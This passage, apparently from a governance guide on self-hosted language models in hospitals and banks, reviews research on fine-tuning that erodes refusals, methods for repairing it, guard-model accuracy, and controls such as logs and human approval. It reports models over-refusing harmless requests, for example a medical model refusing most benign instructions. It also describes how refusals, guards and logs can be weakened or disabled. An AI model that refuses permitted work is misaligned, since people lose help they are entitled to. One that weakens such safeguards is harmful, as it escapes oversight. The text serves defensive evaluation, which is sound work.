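Interference = size of the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions ÷ size of the whole change in the activations.

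A score of 0 would mean that training did not change the refusal directions, and a score of 1 would mean that it changed only those directions. The score rose sharply as the model began to comply. However, this result came from training on a few deliberately harmful examples, which hospitals do not do.

Ordinary fine-tuning may also weaken a model's internal signal towards refusing. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical text. The medical model separated harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly than the original model, and its signal towards refusing was about a quarter weaker. Almost none of that loss came from the layer being examined, so it must have started in earlier layers. The medical model still refused all 100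 plainly harmful requests in a standard test. A weakened signal can evidently be strong enough for blunt requests, but it may leave a smaller margin for refusing disguised ones.

Fine-tuning may also weaken refusals by changing the first few words of a reply. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A reply that begins "I can't" will nearly always continue as a refusal, and one that begins "Here is" as an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed that safety training often works mainly on these opening tokens, and described such training as shallow. A model fine-tuned on thousands of letters learns to start answering at once. If its refusals depended on the opening tokens, a small change to them can undo the refusals.

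An experiment by Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada narrows down why fine-tuning weakens refusals. They trained a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, but replaced the datasets' answers with the model's own. This did far less damage to the model's refusals, and after one pass through the Dolly questions the model was safer than before. The model's own answers also comply with the user's requests, so practice at complying can't be the whole explanation. The unfamiliar content or style of the datasets' answers seems to cause most of the damage, presumably because the weights have to change more to produce them.

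### Small models in medicine, law and finance

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, measured refusals before and after training on medical, legal and financial data. The medical set had 9,502 questions drawn from MedQA, which has multiple-choice questions based on the US medical licensing exam, and PubMedQA, which has yes, no or maybe questions about research papers. The legal and financial sets had 15,000 examples each. Paramkusham used a common method that saves computing power by leaving the model's original weights unchanged and training only a small add-on, called an adapter, equal to less than 0.5% of the model's parameters.

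The test used 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A program counted a reply as a refusal if one of 24 phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared near the start. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Before training | After medicine | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 98.5 | 88.2 | 97.8 | 95.7 |
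| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.5 | 86.7 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| TinyLlama 1B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The clearest drop in refusals was Gemma's after medical training. The original failed to refuse 3 of the 200 requests, and the medical version failed to refuse about 24. Several of the other changes, such as Llama's rise from 17 failures to about 20 after legal training, could easily be chance. TinyLlama refused none of the requests even before training, so a hospital that tested it only after training could wrongly blame its own data for the lack of refusals.

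Medical training also lowered Gemma's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids popular misconceptions, from 53.1 to 46.2 out of 100. Llama's score rose by about two points after legal or financial training. Gemma's drop may be the more serious loss for a hospital that wants accurate letters.

These results are moderately reassuring, but they come from very small models and from short exam questions, which are not much like discharge letters. gpt-oss-120b is about 45 times the size of the larger Gemma model.

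### Medical models in charge of a robot

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with the general models they came from. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a room with three patients and received 270 harmful instructions, for example to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 judged every response against the American Medical Association's ethical principles, and a response counted as a violation if it breached at least one.

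Medical training made no clear difference overall. The average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower in the medical models, but only 7 of the 14 were safer than their originals, the number expected by chance. The UltraMedical models, built on Llama 3 and 3.1, were consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma was less safe than its original, but the 27-billion-parameter version was safer.

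All 17 models in the Llama family had violation rates above 60%, and their average was 80.7%. A hospital should not let any of them control a robot, even those that fine-tuning made safer.

The choice of original model mattered far more than the medical training. The median violation rate was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for closed ones. Among open-weight models, newer and larger ones did better. A hospital that has to host its own model would probably gain more by starting from a recent, large one than by searching for a medical model with a good record.

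A weakness of the study is that GPT models both wrote the instructions and judged the responses, so the same blind spots may affect both. Nakao and Takemoto checked only 45 of the judgements by hand and found them broadly consistent with their own assessments.

### Why some models keep their refusals

Refusals survived fine-tuning in the military model EdgeRunner 20B, which answered no more of the veterans' queries than gpt-oss-20b, the model it came from. Those queries were legitimate, so the result does not show how the model handles illegitimate requests.

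Some tuned models seem safer only because they refuse more of everything. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested eight public variants of a small Llama model and four of a small Qwen model on 15 benchmarks. A Qwen variant trained to call software functions scored about 82.5 out of 100 for safety, against 64.0 for the original, but its score for accepting harmless requests fell from 46.4 to about 16.8. A bank that tested only harmful requests would have counted this as an improvement. By contrast, Vikhr-Instruct, one of the Llama variants, gained 6.2 points on safety and was hardly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

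A vendor's safeguards can also prevent fine-tuning from weakening a model's refusals, or hide the effect. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it complied with fewer harmful requests than the original model. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures during or after training, and the training log included a safety evaluation. OpenAI also flagged their account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten questions in their test. An organisation that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own machines does not have these vendor safeguards.

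Several differences could explain why one model keeps its refusals and another doesn't. The best supported is how new the training answers were to the model, since Fraser and colleagues changed the answers and kept the questions the same. But EdgeRunner 20B doesn't fit this explanation well, because the 1.6 million military records in its training data presumably contained much that was new to it.

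The format of the data may also matter. Fraser and colleagues cite research that found that fine-tuning on examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting weakened safeguards the most. That would be a problem for a hospital fine-tuning a model on its letters, which contain many lists.

Paramkusham suggests that models with strong refusals can lose more of them, which fits Gemma but not gpt-oss-20b. The developer's original safety training may also be more durable in some models than in others. The published cases differ in several of these ways at once, so we can't tell from them which matters most. A bank therefore can't assume that its model will behave like EdgeRunner's or UltraMedical's.

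### How much the result depends on the test

Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety results vary for trivial reasons. They trained each combination of model and data five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They gave every version the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, another standard test. Fine-tuning increased compliance in every combination. But after four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another.

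The same file can also give different answers to the same request, because models usually choose words with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. One tuned model rebuked the user for requesting abuse aimed at Chinese and Asian students, but wrote the abuse on another attempt. The Llama versions complied slightly more often at a higher temperature, while the Mistral versions showed no difference. An organisation should therefore test each request several times, at the settings it will use in production.

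Scoring can introduce much larger errors. The first version of Paramkusham's paper reported that Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse 70% of harmful requests after legal training. His scoring program looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model often typed a curly one. After he corrected this, the figure fell to 10.2%. The revised paper still contains a second conclusion with the old figures, so someone who reads only the end could get the wrong result.

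Judge models can disagree widely too. Han and Takahashi used three to label 275,966 responses, and all three agreed on only 22.4%. Pairs of judges agreed between 36.2% and 53.5% of the time, whereas the judges on the EdgeRunner benchmark agreed more than 98% of the time. Han and Takahashi used the majority label, but found that relying on one judge could turn a measured gain in safety into a measured loss. A Llama variant deliberately modified to remove its refusals scored only 1.9 points below the original on safety. That difference seems implausibly small, which suggests that their safety score detects differences in safety poorly.

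The choice of requests matters at least as much. Chhabra and colleagues gave five fine-tuned models 100 plainly harmful requests, then harmful requests from each model's own field. The medical Llama 2 model complied with none of the first set but with 28.8% of the medical requests. A finance version of Gemma 2 complied with 21.0% of the first set and 71.8% of the financial requests. Chhabra and colleagues don't give the original models' scores on the same requests, so fine-tuning may not be the cause. But a bank that used only a general test would have greatly underestimated how often the finance model complied with harmful financial requests.

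A failure to refuse isn't always harmful. Fraser and colleagues describe a model that responded to a request for insults with a vague complaint about the economy, which their judge counted as compliance. An organisation should have someone read a sample of the responses before it rejects a model based on the numbers.

### A test before and after training

The figures in this example are invented. A bank writes 400 requests that its model should always refuse, such as how to hide a payment from the bank's own auditors. The original model refuses 380 of them, or 95%. After fine-tuning on customer complaints, it refuses 260, or 65%. That is a fall of 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of:

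1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 400 + 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.051, or about 5 points.

For requests of this kind, the true fall is probably between 25 and 35 points.

The formula is good enough here, although it treats the two rounds as separate samples when the bank used the same 400 requests in both. A more exact method counts the requests whose outcome changed. If 120 refusals turned into answers and no answers turned into refusals, the margin is about 4.5 points. If 140 refusals turned into answers and 20 answers turned into refusals, it is about 5.5.

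The margin of error covers only chance variation in which requests the bank wrote. It doesn't cover the judge's mistakes, so the bank still needs to check the judge's decisions against human labels.

It also doesn't cover the differences between training runs. These don't affect this decision, because the bank has tested the file it will use. But when the bank trains again next quarter on newer complaints, it can't assume the old result applies to the new file, because Fraser and colleagues saw a difference of nine points from the seed alone.

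### Turning the test into an acceptance condition

The bank should decide how large a fall it will accept before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent three months on a model will find reasons to accept it. A model with a 30-point fall would fail almost any rule, but small falls are harder to judge.

Suppose the rule is that the refusal rate must fall by less than 5 points even after adding the margin of error. A tuned model that refuses 372 of the 400 requests has fallen by 2 points, but it fails because the margin is 3.3 points, so the true fall could plausibly be 5.3. The lowest score that passes is 374. A bank that finds this too strict can shrink the margin by writing more requests, but it shouldn't ignore the margin.

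A model can pass this rule and still have a serious gap in one category. If the 400 requests cover eight categories, with 50 in each, all six lost refusals could be in the same category, such as fraud. The model's refusal rate for that category would then fall by 12 percentage points. The bank therefore also needs a limit for each category, even though 50 requests are too few for a precise estimate.

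A complete condition might read as follows:

- The tuned model refuses at least 374 of the 400 prohibited requests, and loses no more than three refusals in any category.
- It answers at least as many of the bank's legitimate but sensitive requests as the original did.
- It meets the accuracy target for sorting complaints, and its score on a general test of facts falls by no more than two points.
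- The tests use the instructions, settings and output format that the bank will use in production.
- Approval applies only to the file with the recorded hash. Further training, merging or compression requires a new test.

Nakao and Takemoto cite research suggesting that models refuse less reliably when they have to produce structured commands, such as those a robot or payment system needs, rather than conversation. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window could therefore comply with them once a developer connects it to other software.

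How strict the limits should be depends on how the model is used. Refusals matter little if the model receives only discharge notes through a fixed form, but much more if any of 5,000 employees can question it freely. A bank could also accept a model with weaker refusals if a guard model or another control would catch the requests the model no longer refuses. The bank would need to test the model and the control together and record that approval depends on the control.

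If the model fails, the bank may not need to fine-tune. For many tasks it can put the relevant documents and a few examples into the request and leave the weights unchanged. That usually costs more per request, but the refusals stay as the developer trained them.

### Keeping refusals during training

Training for fewer passes is the easiest precaution. In the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, further passes through the data either increased the loss of refusals or left it at its raised level. A hospital can save a copy of the model after each pass, test every copy, and use the earliest one that writes good enough letters.

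The experiment with self-written answers suggests another approach, in which the original model rewrites the training answers in its own style. This might reduce the damage, but it is too early to rely on it, because the model in the experiment learned nothing new from its own answers, whereas a hospital fine-tunes a model to teach it something new.

Many researchers recommend adding safety examples to the training data, but Paramkusham found that this can greatly weaken refusals. When he mixed the medical data with responses from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations from Anthropic that developers use for safety training, the share of harmful requests that Gemma failed to refuse rose by a further 44.7 percentage points. With financial data, three runs that differed only in the random seed had failure rates of 2%, 15% and 69.5%.

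The likely reason is that most of the responses Paramkusham took from HH-RLHF are helpful answers rather than refusals. Training Gemma on such responses alone, with no medical or financial data, raised its failure rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. He concludes that safety examples probably need to be mostly refusals. His results show that a hospital can't rely on a dataset's reputation for safety, though a well-chosen set might still work.

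His other two methods had little effect on refusals. One trained the model to prefer better responses over worse ones, but the training logs show that it hardly learned to distinguish them. The other merged the medical, legal or financial adapter with a separate safety adapter. This left refusals roughly unchanged and lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by a further 3.8 points.

Asif and Amiri propose RefusalGuard, which penalises changes to the activations along the refusal directions during training but leaves the model free to learn in other directions. It also freezes the original weights and trains small add-on modules, so the signature on the developer's file stays valid and the hospital only has to sign the modules.

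Asif and Amiri report that their tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models resisted harmful requests about as well as the originals, with competitive accuracy on general tasks such as school maths and science questions. The method is promising, but a hospital would be among the first to try it on clinical work and would need engineers who can run a non-standard training process.

### Restoring refusals afterwards

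An organisation that downloads a model someone else has fine-tuned can't change the training, so it can only try to repair the result.

The simplest repair is to remind the model to behave responsibly in every request, but this barely works. Nakao and Takemoto put such a reminder before and after each instruction to the 17 least safe models in their study, and the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminders, the smaller MedGemma model refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, which would make it useless.

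Two papers from November 2026 describe methods for repairing the weights without further training. Both methods find the activation pattern that accompanies refusals in the original model, then alter the tuned model to produce that pattern more strongly.

SPECTRA, by Chhabra and colleagues, limits the repair to the parts of the weights that are most active when the model reads harmful requests, to avoid altering ordinary answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from its own field that each tuned model complied with, and the repair's effect on harmless requests and task accuracy in percentage points.

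| Tuned model | Complied before repair | Complied after repair | Change in harmless requests refused | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8 | 11.6 | +0.2 | 0.0 on both tests |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0 | 6.5 | −0.8 | +1.0 and −2.2 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5 | 7.0 | +0.1 | +3.3 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0 | 5.4 | +0.3 | 0.0 on both tests |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8 | 7.0 | +1.3 | −1.3 |

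These are impressive results, especially for the Gemma finance model, though that model also lost five points on a general reading comprehension test. The Llama finance model improved by only two of the 142 requests in the test. SPECTRA also made most of the models harder to manipulate with prompts designed to get round refusals, but the Gemma finance model did slightly worse against one such attack after the repair.

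The harmless requests were ordinary instructions from Alpaca. A toxicologist's question about lethal combinations of medicines sounds much more dangerous, and the repaired medical model might well refuse it. Chhabra and colleagues also chose separate settings for each model, so a hospital would have to find its own. They don't report how the original models performed, so readers can't tell whether SPECTRA returned refusals to their original level or left them below or above it.

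Han and Takahashi designed SDA to be more convenient. An organisation makes one small patch from the original model, attaches it to any model descended from that original, and can remove it if something goes wrong. They compared SDA with two earlier methods, RESTA and SafetyLock, on the eight Llama variants. The figures are average changes in scores out of 100, and higher is better in every column.

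| Method | Safety | Accepting harmless requests | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDA | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |

The original Llama model scored 55.8 for safety and the eight variants averaged 50.9, so SDA raised the variants' average above the original model's score. One of the eight was the Llama model before its developer trained it to follow instructions or refuse, and at least one other was unsafe by design. The average is therefore weak evidence about models that an organisation has tuned on harmless data. The zero in the last column is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the variants scored only 7.3 out of 100 for knowledge and reasoning before the repair and could not have fallen much further.

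SDA did more harm to scores outside safety on the larger models that a bank is more likely to use. On variants of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised the safety score by 5.6 points but lowered the score for accepting harmless requests by 7.6 and the score for knowledge and reasoning by 2.5. On variants of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the safety score by only 1.3 points and lowered the score for accepting harmless requests by 4.4. Han and Takahashi built the patch from one part of each benchmark and tested it on another part, so it may work less well on other kinds of requests.

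No independent team appears to have replicated either November paper, and the gains reported for SPECTRA and SDA could shrink once someone else tests them, as SafetyLock's did. According to Han and Takahashi, SafetyLock's creators reported cutting harmful responses from about 60% to below 1% on models that had learned from toxic data. When Han and Takahashi applied it to public models, it gained 5.8 points and made the models refuse many more harmless requests. This doesn't refute the original claim, because they used different models, tests and settings, and had a rival method to promote.

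A hospital can still try to repair a failed model, since the repair needs no new training data and takes little computing power. The hospital should treat the repaired file as a new model and run the whole acceptance test on it, including the toxicologist's questions.

Careful training and repair do not protect the hospital from someone who has access to the weights and wants to remove the refusals. In TamperBench, a set of tests for tampering with open-weight models, tampering made all 21 models unsafe. The hospital therefore still needs to check the file's hash each time the system starts.

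## Controls the organisation must supply itself

Microsoft and Nvidia advise layering controls in place of the protections a vendor would run, according to Help Net Security. These include filters, access restrictions, human oversight and rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send. An organisation can update these controls quickly when a new threat appears, whereas retraining a model may take too long.

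| What a vendor runs | What the organisation needs instead |
|---|---|
| Identity checks and the power to close an account | Named users with approved purposes |
| Rate limits, and an isolated environment for the model's tools | Limits on data and tools |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Guard models |
| Monitoring for misuse | Logs, and staff who read them |
| Requests for confirmation in the vendor's own app | Human approval for consequential steps |
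| Custody of the weights | Protection against unauthorised changes |
| The power to repair or withdraw a model | A way to suspend the system and restore an earlier version |

The UK AI Security Institute points out that companies with closed-weight models control every point of access, so they can enforce their usage policies. A bank can gain much the same control by making its own gateway the only way for staff to reach the model.

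### Users, purposes and tools

Each user needs her own login, tied to the purposes the bank has approved for her. If staff share a "complaints team" account, nobody can tell which of them sent a particular request. Signs of sharing include activity on the account of someone who is on leave or has left the bank. A system that the bank approved for sorting complaints may also end up drafting credit decisions, which a manager can discover by reading a sample of requests each month. TechTarget's *Beyond the hype*, a guide for chief information officers, recommends that each use have a named business owner and a fallback for when the model is unavailable.

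A model can only produce text unless engineers connect it to tools, programs that look up an account or make a payment when the model calls them. These tools often run under a service account, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. If that account can read every customer's record, a clerk can use the model to see an account she isn't allowed to open. The tool should therefore use the clerk's own permissions. To test this, a bank can create a fictitious customer and have someone without access to his record ask the model about him.

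TechTarget also advises listing every action the system can take and checking the model's output against business rules before another system uses it. For example, a refund tool could reject any refund above $500, whatever the model outputs.

Some limits on data don't need AI. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (Broyde and Joshi, 2026) tested simple text patterns on 1,664 synthetic clinical queries, half of which contained patient identifiers such as names and record numbers. The patterns wrongly flagged one harmless query and missed about 24 of the 832 that contained identifiers. Checking each query took a twentieth of a millisecond. A hospital could run such a filter on any text that leaves the system. It would probably miss more identifiers in real notes, which contain misspelt names and odd abbreviations, so someone should also check a sample of outgoing text by hand.

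### How well guard models work on professional text

A guard model usually scores each text on how likely it is to break a policy, and the organisation sets the threshold at which the guard flags it. The detection rate is the share of prohibited requests that the guard flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

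*Safety-Flag* (2026) found that, on general text, Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless ones. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, missed 10.9% and wrongly flagged 13.1%. General-purpose language models used for the same task missed 18.2% on average and wrongly flagged 32.9%, so a bank that uses its main model as its own guard can expect many false alarms.

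Professional text is harder to screen because the harm can depend on a technical term. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request is for ways to mislead anyone who relies on the valuation. The team, from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, built a guard for finance, medicine and law and compared it with existing ones. Each cell below gives the detection rate and then the false-alarm rate for requests, in percent.

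| Guard | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 90.3 / 2.3 | 85.8 / 2.1 | 92.3 / 2.8 |
| Aegis, strict version (Nvidia) | 81.8 / 6.7 | 67.9 / 3.2 | 84.7 / 10.3 |
| WildGuard | 75.5 / 3.9 | 70.0 / 2.9 | 80.5 / 2.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 60.4 / 4.6 | 60.1 / 15.6 | 54.0 / 7.5 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B (Google) | 1.0 / 0.0 | 23.9 / 0.3 | 6.3 / 0.0 |

ExpGuard's lead is probably smaller in practice. A language model wrote the requests in the specialist parts of both the training set and the test set, using terms from Wikipedia, so ExpGuard had trained on text very similar to the test. Bank employees checked the financial labels, but the medical and legal labels came only from language models. Some labels are also debatable. The dataset marks a question about using offshore trusts to protect assets from tax as unsafe, but a private bank's tax adviser might have good reasons to ask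 it.

In medicine, the kind of harm matters a great deal. For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 dangerous medical queries on subjects such as poisoning and deliberate overdose. The smallest Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion parameters, caught 98.6% of them and wrongly flagged 7.4% of 1,000 harmless exam questions. OpenAI's moderation service caught 46.0% and wrongly flagged 0.2%. For two other guards, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian, the paper's detection rates don't match its own counts of blocked queries, so those rates are best treated as approximate.

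A small ShieldGemma model caught roughly 95% or more of the same queries, while the larger one caught 23.9% of the medical requests in ExpGuard's test. The difference in size may matter, but a likelier explanation is that ExpGuard's requests include professional misconduct, such as misleading doctors about a patient's scan. A guard's high score on poisoning doesn't show that it would catch hospital staff seeking help to falsify records.

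The harmless exam questions were also fairly easy to classify. Llama Guard wrongly blocked one about which infusion rates of two sedatives depress breathing in intensive care and how clinicians can prevent it. A toxicologist routinely asks questions like that, so the false-alarm rate on her questions could be far above 7.4%.

Blocking requests can make a model's responses less helpful. When Li and colleagues put the small Llama Guard in front of a Llama model that already gave few unsafe answers, unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%. But the score for offering safe, useful help fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because users got only a block message where the model would have pointed them to safer advice. A hospital with a public chatbot should write its own message for blocked requests and include an emergency number.

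Newer or larger guards are not reliably better, so an organisation that updates its guard has to test it again. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on synthetic text based on the rules of several professions. Llama Guard 2 caught 82.8% of harmful financial texts, version 3 caught 49.0% and version 4 caught 60.6%. But version 2's scores also imply that nearly half the financial texts it flagged were harmless. IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian caught 86.0% of the harmful financial texts, while the 5-billion-parameter model caught 74.3%. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none.

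An organisation can also train a guard on its own policy, which seems to help a great deal. Broyde and Joshi, who work for Google Cloud, tested this with a fictional healthcare company whose assistant must not reveal patient identifiers, diagnose or prescribe, use difficult language, or agree with insults about the clinic. On 1,000 texts, training raised a small guard's accuracy from 86.8% to 98.9%, close to the 99.2% achieved by a Gemini model in the cloud. The guard took 39 milliseconds per text on a laptop, compared with 569 for Gemini, and it would work without a network connection.

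However, the test conditions favoured the guard, because a language model wrote the texts, half of them broke a rule, and clinicians didn't review the full set. In a separate test on medical ethics, the untrained guard's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 80.1% when the researchers removed giveaway words such as "fake" and "bypass" from the requests, so the guard had evidently been relying partly on vocabulary.

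Hospitals and banks can find evaluations that use text from their own field, but none of these evaluations used live requests from a bank or hospital. Each organisation therefore still needs its own test, for which it can reuse the prohibited requests it wrote to check refusals after fine-tuning.

### What the alerts cost

In this invented example, a bank's staff send 100,000 requests a month, of which 50 are prohibited. The guard catches 90% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted ones, which is close to ExpGuard's performance in its own test.

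Real cases flagged: 50 × 0.90 = 45

False alarms: 99,950 × 0.02 = 1,999

Total alerts: 45 + 1,999 = 2,044

Only about one alert in 45 is real because real cases are rare, as they are in backdoor scans. In a test set where half the requests are prohibited, 98% of the same guard's alerts would be real. A bank should therefore ask a supplier for the detection and false-alarm rates, and use them to work out how many alerts to expect from its own traffic.

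Someone has to read all 2,044, which is about 97 per working day. If it takes five minutes to dismiss a false alarm and four hours to investigate a real case, the work comes to:

(1,999 × 5 minutes) + (45 × 4 hours) ≈ 167 + 180 = 347 hours a month

A reviewer who has 130 hours a month left after holidays, training and meetings can handle a little over a third of that workload, so the bank needs 2.7 reviewers. They would cover only office hours, so an alert on Friday night would wait until Monday. The next table uses different assumptions. Its last two rows use rates from Li and colleagues' medical test to show the range, and a bank's own rates would differ.

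| Assumption | Alerts | Real cases caught | Real cases missed | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2,044 | 45 | 5 | 2.7 |
| A false alarm takes 15 minutes to dismiss | 2,044 | 45 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Small Llama Guard 3: 98.6% detection, 7.4% false alarms | 7,445 | 49 | 1 | 6.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation service: 46% detection, 0.2% false alarms | 223 | 23 | 27 | 0.8 |

Catching the last few cases, which raises the total caught from 45 to 49, takes 3.5 more reviewers. That may be worthwhile if a missed case could kill a patient, but probably isn't if it would only lead to a rude email.

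The bank could avoid most of this work by automatically blocking every flagged request, but it would then block 1,999 legitimate requests a month. That is 2% of all its requests, about the same share that the strictest model refused in the invented military example. A bank that chose a reduced-refusal model to avoid losing legitimate work could therefore find that its guard blocks just as much. A reasonable compromise is to block automatically only on the most dangerous subjects and let staff continue with other flagged requests while a reviewer checks the alerts.

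A second model can also check the first one's alerts, but checking all of them can make results worse. When Broyde and Joshi simulated having Gemini review every text their small guard flagged, missed violations rose from 9 to 16 out of 500, because Gemini overruled some correct flags. Only 3 violations were missed when the small guard decided the clear cases and Gemini reviewed only the uncertain ones, 1.9% of all texts. A self-hosting bank would have to run the second model on its own machines too, to keep the most sensitive requests in-house.

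A guard produces no alert when it misses a prohibited request, and reading a random sample of unflagged requests is unlikely to reveal the misses. In the first example, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including any of the five requests the guard missed. The bank can instead plant 100 prohibited requests a month among the real ones. If the guard normally catches about 90 of them and suddenly catches 70, something has changed. The planted requests also test the reviewers, who see 44 false alarms for every real case and may start dismissing alerts without reading them.

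### Logs that allow a reconstruction

A self-hosting bank has only the records it decides to keep. For each request, it should record who sent it, the model's reply, the guard's score, the hash of the model file and the version of any standing instructions. If the model used tools, the bank should also record each action and the name of anyone who approved it. TechTarget treats missing links between requests, tool use and final actions as a red flag.

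Suppose a bank's model reads a complaint and sends a $4,800 refund to the wrong customer. The AI system has logged the conversation, but the payment system has logged only that "AI service" made a payment. On a busy day, dozens of refunds may go out in the same minute, and investigators would have to guess which conversation led to which payment. Recording the same reference number at every step from complaint to payment lets them match the two. The bank can look for gaps before anything goes wrong by picking ten recent refunds and asking someone from another team to trace each one back to its request.

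The log is a risk because it collects the most sensitive information that staff type. A hospital's log will contain patients' notes, so it needs at least as much protection as the patient records, including a record of who reads it. The hospital also has to decide how long to keep the entries. Deleting them after a month limits the damage from a theft, but the hospital may need them if a patient complains about a letter a year later.

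### Human approval

TechTarget argues that human oversight counts as a control only when it is "specific, timed and enforceable", and that an approval step doesn't count if the model decides when to ask for it. The payment system should therefore reject any large refund without a named approver, whatever the model has written. The approver also needs to see the amount, the account and the original complaint to make an informed decision.

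Approval usually fails because people get into the habit of approving without checking. An employee who approves 400 refunds a day at 30 seconds each spends 3 hours and 20 minutes on them, and after a few weeks without an error she will be tempted to approve them unread. If she does, the bank can see in the log that her typical approval time has fallen to, say, four seconds. It can also test her by adding a few refunds with deliberate mistakes, which the payment system would stop if she approved them.

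Organisations should require approval only for steps that are hard to undo, because people who have to approve everything stop paying attention. A doctor who signs a discharge letter should check the doses but doesn't need to approve the greeting. The software can help her check the doses by showing the prescription beside the draft.

### Misuse by insiders

Casper and colleagues list use without oversight as one reason open-weight models are hard to manage. If a hospital laboratory technician asks a vendor's hosted model for help with a poison, the vendor may notice even if the hospital doesn't, but if the model runs on the hospital's own machines, nobody will notice unless the hospital checks. There seem to be no published figures on how often employees misuse self-hosted models, so disagreement about this risk rests mostly on reasoning.

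The usual reply is that an employer knows its users better than a vendor does. A hospital knows a technician's job, current work and manager, and can ask her for an explanation. The vendor may be unable to tell which of the hospital's 5,000 employees sent a request, because the hospital's software may send everyone's requests through a single account. The reply is convincing for ordinary misuse by ordinary staff, such as looking up a neighbour's records, as long as the employer reads its alerts.

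The guard and its logs are a much less convincing control on the people who run the system, because an engineer who maintains the model can often switch off the guard and delete the logs. The hospital should copy the logs to a separate system that the engineer can't change, and require someone outside the engineer's team to approve changes to the guard. An hour of requests without guard scores, or a gap in the log numbering, is then a reason to investigate.

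Senior managers may also be able to override the review. A sales director who wants the model to write misleading letters to customers, for example, could tell the reviewers to ignore the alerts. A vendor would have no reason to protect him, though it probably wouldn't recognise the letters as misleading. Internal auditors or an outside firm can give the bank some of the same independence if they can read a random sample of the logs and report directly to the board.

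### Protecting the weights and settings

If a hospital fine-tunes a model on discharge letters, the model may repeat passages from them, so a stolen copy could expose patients. The hospital should limit who can read the model file. Unusually large transfers from the server are the most likely sign of theft. An employee who takes a copy of the original published model gains nothing, since he could have downloaded it himself.

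A hospital that already checks the model's hash at start-up can add integrity checks at other times. TechRadar's *Five questions to test whether an AI stack is truly under your control*, an opinion piece by a company founder, recommends them when a team builds or deploys the system and after any suspected incident. It also recommends that the record of changes cover safety filters, standing instructions and the sources from which the model retrieves documents.

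That wider scope matters because someone can disable a control without changing the weights. If an engineer raises the guard's alert threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, the guard will flag very little, and the model's hash will still match. The bank may notice only that alerts have fallen from 2,000 a month to 50 while traffic has stayed the same. It should treat a month with unusually few alerts as a possible fault. It should also require one person to propose a change to the settings and another to approve it.

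### Suspension, rollback and incidents

When a hosted model misbehaves, the vendor can restore an earlier version for every customer at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A hospital that hosts its own model needs someone on duty at all hours with the authority to switch it off without committee approval. That person should also be able to suspend part of the system, for instance by disconnecting the model's tools while doctors continue to use it for drafts.

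Returning to an earlier version means restoring the weights, instructions, guard and software together, because nobody has tested the old weights with the new instructions. TechRadar asks how quickly an organisation can restore the previous state, and the hospital won't know until it has tried. Restoring a version also restores its flaws, so if the hospital replaced the old model because people had found a way to manipulate it, the hospital has to add a filter for that trick before going back. If the fault was in the original download, no earlier version will help, and the hospital needs a different model or a manual process.

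Before restoring anything, the hospital should save the faulty file and the logs, which it may need to find out what happened. It also has to deal with the work the model has already done. A hospital that discharges 5,000 patients a month and notices a fault after six days has about 1,000 letters to check. If each log entry includes the model's hash, staff can list the affected letters in minutes. If the fault came from the developer, the hospital should report it, since other hospitals may be running the same file without a vendor to warn them.

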